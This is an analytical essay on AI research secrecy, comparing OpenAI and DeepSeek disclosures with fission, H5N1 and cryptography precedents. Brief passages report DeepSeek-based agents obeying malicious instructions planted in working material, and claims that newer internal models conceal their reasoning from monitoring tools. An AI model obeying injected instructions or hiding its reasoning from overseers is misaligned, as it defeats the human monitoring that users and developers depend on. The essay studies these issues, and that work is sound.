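OpenAI's account of its GPT-2 decision has changed. In 2025, its *How we think about safety and alignment* described the handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and linked it to an old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He had been closely involved in the release and said the idea of a sudden jump had played no part in it. The 2019 announcement supports him, since it gives concern about malicious use as the reason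 for the decision and does not mention AGI.

Brundage objected more to the burden of proof he saw in the new account, under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* similarly warned against concluding that OpenAI had looked silly before understanding exactly what the mistake was.

The full GPT-2 model has been available to everyone since November 2019. If the delay had been preventing a lot of misuse, there should have been a surge after the final release, but none became apparent. GPT-2 was most likely too weak to do much damage. That makes the delay look unnecessary in retrospect, but it does not show that the decision was unreasonable before anyone had run the tests, and it is weak evidence about stronger models.

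Later falls in training costs are also weak evidence against the original decision to withhold GPT-2. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how cheaply anyone could retrain the smallest version of GPT-2 five years later. But OpenAI never withheld that version, and the price in 2024 doesn't show what a spammer could afford in 2019.

### GPT-4's undisclosed design

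OpenAI withheld far more four years later. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It cites both "the competitive landscape" and safety as its reasons. OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of transparency. This differed from the withholding of GPT-2 because the public could use the finished model but could not read how OpenAI had made it.

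Some of the withheld information seems to have come out within months. In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said was GPT-4's design, a very large "mixture of experts", in which only some parts of the model are used for any given word. OpenAI did not confirm it.

Rivals caught up without copying that design. Sixteen months after GPT-4's release, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) introduced an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters and reported that it performed comparably to GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks. Meta chose not to use a mixture of experts because it wanted a model that was simpler to train. If the SemiAnalysis account is right, Meta reached similar performance with a different design.

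It is hard to trace any safety benefit to OpenAI's secrecy, or to rule one out. The company did not say which details were dangerous or how long they would remain so, and its commercial motive would have led it to withhold much the same things.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, is closer to a test of how long a method can stay secret. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, given one attempt at each problem, solved an average of 74% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

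When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with more computation, both during training and when answering. It did not describe the training procedure or the data. OpenAI also hid the model's full reasoning from users and showed them only a summary. It gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor reasoning that had not been trained to look acceptable.

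The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. It scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for the latest version of o1. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explained the method:

1. Start with a language model that has finished its general training.
2. Give it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.
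3. Have it write several answers to each problem, and reward those that are correct and in the right format.
4. Adjust the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely, and repeat.

This procedure alone raised the competition score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a small set of worked examples at the start and further training to make the reasoning readable. It also described two failed approaches, scoring every step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps. It did not publish its training data or its full training code.

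Other researchers moved much faster after DeepSeek published its paper. Within about a week, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had produced the same kind of learning in a small model that played a number game, using less than $30 of computing. This was a toy version, but it shows how much more useful it is to have a method than to know only that one exists. Researchers already knew from OpenAI's announcement which direction to search in, and DeepSeek's paper also showed them which simple version worked and which attractive ideas to avoid.

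The 130 days between o1 and R1 are an imperfect measure of how long rediscovery took. DeepSeek's researchers were already working on the problem. They had published the learning algorithm used for R1 in February 2024, before o1 was public, and previewed a reasoning model that November, only ten weeks after o1. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a similar method in the same week as R1, which also suggests that the idea was within reach of several groups. But OpenAI had the method for some time before it announced o1, so the secret lasted longer than 130 days.

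Publication gave smaller laboratories a way to build reasoning models and let outsiders study reasoning text that OpenAI had kept hidden. But it also carried risks. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The danger comes more from the model than from the published recipe, though the recipe makes it easier for others to build models with equally weak protection.

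There is no public evidence that OpenAI used its lead to slow down for safety work. Secrecy might have eased the worry about AGI by allowing such a slowdown.

### Biology: missing data and vetted readers

Developers of biological models have tried to publish most of a result and remove the dangerous part. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, learned from DNA much as language models learn from text. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues published its weights, code and training data in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025). From the training data they had left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and their tests confirmed that the model performed poorly on those viruses.

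Omitting data gives only partial protection. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. The recovery was limited, and predicting a property of a virus on a computer is still far from making one. Omitting data therefore raises the skill and effort required, which may deter casual users without stopping a competent team.

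In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) restricted who could read the withheld material. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers, led from Microsoft, found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. They did this on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, they worked confidentially with the makers of the screening software on a fix. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

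*Science* published the paper in October 2025, about two years after the project began. The sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that decides who may have them. Applicants must say who they are and why they want the material.

This case resembles a software flaw more than GPT-2 does, because there was a repair, a small number of companies could install it, and the researchers waited until it was ready. The screening companies needed the details, but the public did not. Still, the vetting protects only the detailed material. Anyone can read the idea in the paper, and the design tools were already freely available, so a skilled group could repeat some of the work. It is also too early to say how well the vetting will stop a determined applicant with a false identity.

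### The lag between closed and open-weight models

Another way to estimate how long an advantage lasts is to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. AISI's 2026 estimate, mentioned above, is four to six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. A year earlier, it had estimated about one year. The two organisations use different tests, which may explain some of the difference between their figures.

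These numbers measure how long open-weight models took to match the performance of closed ones, not how long developers took to rediscover the methods behind them. Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method in January 2025 and sells a model that uses it from January 2026. An open-weight model matches that model's performance in May 2026, so the measured lag is four months. If the open developer had only just found the method, rediscovery took 16 months. If a closed rival had found it in June 2025 without announcing it, rediscovery took five months. If the open developer used more data and a different method, nobody has rediscovered the original one.

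The lag also depends on decisions unrelated to discovery. A company may hold back a finished model for commercial reasons or safety testing, or tune a model to do well on popular tests. The lag would grow if a leading open developer stopped publishing its weights, even if its researchers knew as much as before.

### How withheld knowledge spreads

Withheld results can spread when employees change jobs, as well as through rediscovery. Seven people signed the original GPT-2 announcement. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic, and a fourth, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Even when a contract forbids former employees to reveal secrets, they still remember which experiments weren't worth running.

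Leaks can quickly defeat a staged release. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies were circulating online about a week later. Vetting fails if even one recipient lets the weights out, because the files are easy to copy.

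Thieves may want an AI developer's methods as well as its model weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. Such thefts are probably more common than public cases suggest, since victims don't always notice or announce them.

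A company can also learn from a rival's product by training its own model on that product's answers, a technique called distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small model, Alpaca, to follow instructions using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Generating the examples cost less than $500. Through distillation, a new model can gain much of the original model's ability without its developer learning how the original was trained.

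Reasoning text is especially valuable for training other models. A mid-sized open model that DeepSeek trained on examples from R1 solved 72.6% of the competition problems, while the same model trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. OpenAI therefore had a practical reason to hide o1's reasoning from competitors. In January 2025, it said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later said that it had not done so deliberately, although the web pages in its training data included answers from OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, so it is unclear how much of R1 counts as rediscovery.

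The last channel is the mere news that something works. Howard thought that showing a problem could be solved was often harder than the engineering that followed. A company can't easily hide this if it wants to sell the result, because releasing the product reveals that the problem can be solved. But it can still withhold the graph that shows competitors where the improvement came from.

Better computer security would help prevent theft but not distillation. To stop distillation, a company has to pick out the customers doing it from millions of ordinary ones.

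### Judging harms that did not happen

These cases can show how long a result stayed out of others' hands, what it cost to reproduce, and whether a fix was ready before publication. They are much weaker evidence of whether withholding prevented any harm. One would expect to see no attacks if secrecy worked, but also if the result was harmless, if potential abusers weren't interested, or if they abused it and nobody noticed.

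Comparisons can narrow the possibilities. The final release of GPT-2 allowed a crude before-and-after comparison, which gave some evidence against a large benefit from the delay. Researchers could make better comparisons in controlled trials by giving some participants the withheld part of a result and others only the published part, as the biology trials did with access to language models. Screening companies can count how many test designs pass screening before and after a repair. These tests measure what a result would let people do, which is easier to establish than how many people would have done it.

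It is hard to measure whether withholding results delays AGI. A delay of a few weeks would not show up in any record, and researchers cannot compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had published o1's training method in September 2024. At most, they can measure whether rivals' models fell further behind while a method was secret, but several other things also affect that gap during that time.

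The sample is also biased. GPT-2 and o1 are well known partly because others reproduced them and announced it. A method that one laboratory has kept to itself for three years would not appear in these figures, so secrecy probably lasts longer than the known cases suggest.

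## What do nuclear physics, biology and cryptography show about withholding research?

Outsiders can only guess what OpenAI gained by keeping o1's training method secret. Historians know far more about some older scientific secrets, because archives have opened and many of the people involved have given their accounts. In nuclear physics, influenza research and cryptography, the effect of secrecy depended heavily on what else a reader needed to use the withheld result.

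### Szilard's campaign for silence on fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien.

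In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

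Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, promising to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia. After German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in mid-March, Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who then asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers.

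On 31 March Szilard's group cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and the organisers enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*. Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now".

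Weart describes several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team feared that others would publish first, which might cost it the money to develop nuclear power. It also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by two little-known refugees. A news release wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced the crucial result. The French greatly overestimated counterfactual possession, thinking that laboratories everywhere were working on the question when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment.

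In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of the reaction to the discovery, says the idea of a bomb was "common knowledge" by then, but the measurement gave governments a reason to take it seriously.

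### Self-censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors, and in May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process because they had not seen its connection with fission. A month later Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, in Germany, suggested making an explosive from a new element produced in a reactor.

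The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organise a more effective system. Journal editors agreed to send fission papers to his committee, which cleared the harmless ones and circulated the others to a small group of researchers. He told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission. Physicists ran the system without government involvement, years before US law made information about nuclear weapons "born secret".

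Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb.

### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption and found it low enough. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked too. German physicists later measured much higher absorption in graphite, a form of carbon, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

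Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the usual account, in which an error by the physicist Walther Bothe led Germany to give up on graphite. Both countries' physicists measured how far neutrons spread through graphite, a distance *L*, and calculated absorption from it:

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

Here σₐ is the absorption cross section, the effective target area of a nucleus for absorbing a neutron. The scattering cross section, σₛ, is the equivalent area for deflecting one, and *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume. Both sides used about 4 barns (a unit of area) for σₛ, but the modern value is 4.93, so both overestimated absorption.

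Correcting this error reduces Bothe's result from 9.2 to 7.7 thousandths of a barn. Pure carbon would have given about 3.2. A German colleague had calculated that no chain reaction was possible above 7.8, so even the corrected figure was barely below the limit.

The trouble was boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The German graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 in the purest American graphite. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, detected the boron in April 1941. By February 1942 the German army knew about it, but thought it was practically impossible to make purer carbon. Coke, the raw material for graphite, was also scarce in Germany and needed for steel. The Americans found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite production the highest wartime priority.

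The secret therefore probably mattered less than Weart supposed. Werner Heisenberg had predicted almost the same value for pure carbon in 1939, and Hanle found the impurity a year after Fermi's measurement. Publication might have led the Germans to look for boron some months earlier, but it would not have given them better coke. Park and colleagues make a good case about Germany, but they leave open how the figure might have helped the Soviet programme, which also neglected carbon at first.

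### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to study how influenza might spread among people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the manuscripts. By then the main result was already public. Tiki-Toki's *H5N1*, a timeline of the affair, lists magazine reports on Fouchier's work from September 2011.

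In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions but leaving out details that would help someone make the viruses. Only selected scientists would receive the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant flu papers?* The advice was not binding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that *Science* and *Nature* both held off publication. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted about a year.

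The board reconsidered in March, after the researchers revised their papers and presented more data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further changes. The majority thought the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the information might help health officials recognise dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation against pandemics.

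The six dissenters studied the same Fouchier manuscript but concluded that the virus was transmissible and apparently as dangerous as the original strain, so the paper could enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted that the mutations would soon be much use for surveillance, because viruses in nature might evolve differently.

All the members agreed that there was no workable way to share sensitive details only with those who needed them. Many of the obstacles were legal. For example, fundamental research is normally exempt from US export controls, but it can lose that exemption if the researchers accept limits on publication. The vetted access that Wittmann and colleagues later arranged for their protein designs is the kind of mechanism the board lacked.

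The government approved publication in April 2012, and both papers appeared by the end of June. No known attack has been based on either, which is consistent with the majority's view of the danger but is weak evidence for it.

### US policy moves from papers to experiments

The NSABB also concluded that risk management should start before a manuscript is finished. A US policy issued as the board met in March 2012 required earlier review of some research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012) notes that the review could lead the government to classify the research or stop funding it.

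In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. It also called for a permanent policy, but in September Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed the deadline for it.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, finally published in July 2026, bans federal funding for experiments likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review borderline proposals. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could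 make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have set up the reviews and issued detailed guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

The policy has much weaker provisions on publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous experiments, and tells institutions not to release information that would compromise national security. It generally allows purely computational work, although a government group will monitor the use of AI in biology. The U.S. Government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded experiments. Similar conditions on grants could influence AI research at universities, but would have little effect on companies that fund their own.

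### The secret discovery of public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages generally had to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need, because anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the recipient can decrypt it. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

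In a toy version of Cocks's method, the recipient multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the result, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, someone calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient, who knows the two primes, can work out a private exponent, 7. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Real keys use primes so large that nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product.

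Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* describes Cocks's method as essentially RSA, which three researchers at MIT developed in 1977. Williamson's was remarkably similar to the method Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. Outsiders therefore took about six years to rediscover the general idea, four to rediscover Cocks's method and two to rediscover Williamson's. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, and Diffie later accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel (Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*).

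GCHQ did not disclose its work until December 1997, two decades after the method had become public. LinuxSecurity's *The Birth of Public-Key Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists* says the agency wanted to hide how closely it was working with the US National Security Agency (NSA). That reason would have applied even to a harmless result. This result was largely defensive, since public-key methods now protect payments and private messages. If academics had not found them independently, the public might have waited much longer for that protection.

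### The NSA asks for voluntary review

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, worried that public research on cryptography would make interception harder. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that publishing such research might break export law. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper while it took legal advice, although *Scientific American* had already described the method. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by the computer scientist George Davida, then withdrew it after protests.

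The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, tried persuasion instead. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers submitted papers, but public research continued to grow, and the NSA never gained anything like Breit's control over fission papers.

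Both systems were voluntary, so the lack of legal force can't explain the difference. Breit's reviewers were fellow physicists who shared the authors' fear of Germany. The NSA asked for help from people who often wanted stronger encryption than it did, and its interests gave them reason to doubt its judgement about which papers were dangerous.

### How AI compares

| | Fission, 1939–40 | H5N1, 2011–12 | Public-key cryptography, 1970s | AI capabilities research |
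|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capable researchers** | A few laboratories for the key measurements | A small number of specialist groups | Few working on it, though many mathematicians could have | Many thousands, but few with access to the largest computers |
| **Rare materials** | Uranium, and very pure graphite or heavy water | Virus samples and secure laboratories | None | Advanced chips for frontier training, much less for using a finished model |
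| **Commercial value** | Possible, but years away | Little directly | Very large, though not obvious at first | Very large and immediate |
| **Defence** | None against the explosion itself | Vaccines and surveillance, both slow | The discovery was itself a defence | Often available for software, weaker against deception, unproven against misaligned AGI |

Many more people are looking for better AI methods than were looking for public-key cryptography, so rediscovery should usually be faster. The likely exceptions are methods that can't be found without running experiments on thousands of chips.

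Access to materials is the most important point in the comparison with fission. According to CERN Courier, some scientists on the American bomb project told policymakers that the underlying ideas couldn't be kept secret, and that many others could make bombs if they obtained fissionable material. The nearest equivalent to that material in AI is chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would track chips and prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. But if methods improve 6-fold a year, the central estimate given earlier, a run at that limit in two years would match a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations today. A limit on materials therefore loses its effect much faster in AI than in nuclear physics.

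### Lessons for misuse

The graphite dispute suggests asking what an attacker would still lack after reading a paper. A fraudster who downloads a voice-cloning tool needs little more than a computer and a telephone, so withholding the tool could provide a great deal of protection until someone else builds one. A novice with a model's advice on making a virus still needs materials and laboratory skill, so withholding the advice may add little protection unless the novice finds planning hardest, as was often the case in the biology trial.

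The H5N1 review is the closest precedent for judging individual AI papers. It shows that experts can disagree widely even with the full manuscript, months to consider it and a classified briefing. Reviewers of AI research can often test the disputed question in a controlled trial. They would also need to set up vetted access before the first difficult case. Otherwise, withholding a method from attackers would also withhold it from defenders, as GCHQ's silence did for several years.

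### Lessons for AGI

Fission is the better guide to AGI, because the readers Szilard feared were skilled scientists working for a rival power. Similarly, a cheaper training method is most useful to the laboratories best able to build on it. Joliot's refusal also shows that one capable group can end an informal agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

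Commercial incentives now partly favour secrecy. Joliot's team expected to lose money by staying silent, whereas an AI company can profit from a method it keeps secret. University researchers' careers still depend on publishing first, much as physicists' did in 1939. Two ideas from that period could help them, and both would cost little compared with a frontier training run. Breit promised eventual publication with the original date, and Szilard proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications.

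The nuclear and AI cases differ more in their aims than in their incentives. Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, and he helped persuade the US government to support the research that led to an American one. By that standard, secrecy succeeded if it slowed Germany at all. People who fear misaligned AGI need every laboratory to wait, including the one that keeps the secret, but Breit's committee never tried to slow the American programme. Its example is more relevant to people who trust a particular developer or country to build AGI safely and want to protect its lead.

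## What is lost when AI research is kept secret?

GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography but kept it secret, and the public would have gone without it for two more decades if academics had not discovered it too. AI companies that keep their research secret can also deprive people of knowledge they need. How much people lose depends on how much the companies withhold and whether anyone else can supply it.

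### How closed the field is

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers from four American universities gave 13 AI developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models, including training data, risks and effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

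The averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had revised their criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Much of the index also covers matters other than research, such as energy use. But the whole industry discloses little about training data and training computation, among other topics. Companies that publish their models' weights are not necessarily open about anything else. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all done so, and the researchers found all three "quite opaque".

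John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues counted scientific papers instead, in *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* (July 2026). They identified 317 AI unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that had existed between 1998 and 2025, and looked for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author. More than half of the companies had none. Together, the unicorns produced about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reprints an article from *Science* about the results.

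That figure makes the industry look more secretive than it is. The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work, and it excludes Google and Meta because they are not private startups. Also, a company that has never published is not evidence that the field is becoming more closed.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of a change. The study used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one industry author has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Yet papers have become more open. The proportion sharing both code and data rose from 11% to 64%, and since 2018 papers with industry authors have generally documented their experiments better than purely academic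 ones.

Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage. If so, the papers could become more open while the most valuable research stopped appearing at the conferences. The falling share may also partly reflect the growth of academic AI, since the number of papers at these conferences rose tenfold.

Google DeepMind is the best-known laboratory to have become more restrictive about publishing. In 2025, seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times that vetting had become stricter and bureaucracy had increased, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A current researcher said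 they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

### Commercial and safety motives

DeepMind's reported choices suggest a largely commercial motive. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times the company had held back work in which Google's models performed poorly. Publishing such results would give criminals little help and would not bring AGI closer. The company had reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The motive there is harder to judge, because attackers might exploit those weaknesses.

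AI companies also have less legal protection when they publish than companies in some other industries. In the *Science* article, the AI researcher Nur Ahmed contrasts them with drug companies, whose patents protect published discoveries. Google patented parts of the transformer, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla doubts that anybody is paying to use them.

Safety concerns and commercial self-interest usually lead a company to the same decision about whether to publish. They lead to different decisions when a result is embarrassing but harmless, or when disclosing it would help outsiders prepare for danger but weaken the company's competitive position. What a company does in those cases is better evidence of its motives than its general statements are.

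### Claims that outsiders can't check

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research, but cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks.

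When evidence is kept secret, the public can't check much of the reasoning based on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

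An earlier comparison shows how much a summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

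So the public statement was consistent with the private estimate but gave readers a milder impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

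This is a serious answer, because a confidential review allows some outside scrutiny without publishing the methods. METR could also say which important evidence it had been unable to discuss. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it access to their models. But everyone else still has to rely on one evaluator's judgement, and on the company's willingness to invite it in.

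### Safety research on older models

Outside researchers can usually study only the models that companies release. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models. But METR's separate work at Anthropic covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October.

Leaving out a company's internal models can change a study's conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend.

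Academic safety researchers may also be working on protections that no longer work on newer models. A team might spend a year building software that searches a model's written reasoning for dangerous plans. If the newest internal models conceal their reasoning, as the people who spoke to Axios claimed, the software could fail on them, and the team would have no way of finding out.

Open-weight models are a partial remedy. They trail the best closed models by only a few months, and researchers can alter them and examine their internal workings, which companies rarely allow with closed models. Many safety questions don't require the newest model, but some problems appear only at the frontier, and those may matter most for AGI. Companies could invite more evaluators to study these problems, but a few evaluators under confidentiality agreements can't replace a field in which people publish, repeat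 and correct each other's work.

### Late information for the public and legislators

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that Google said it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a tool for online research, weeks before it published the tool's safety report. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

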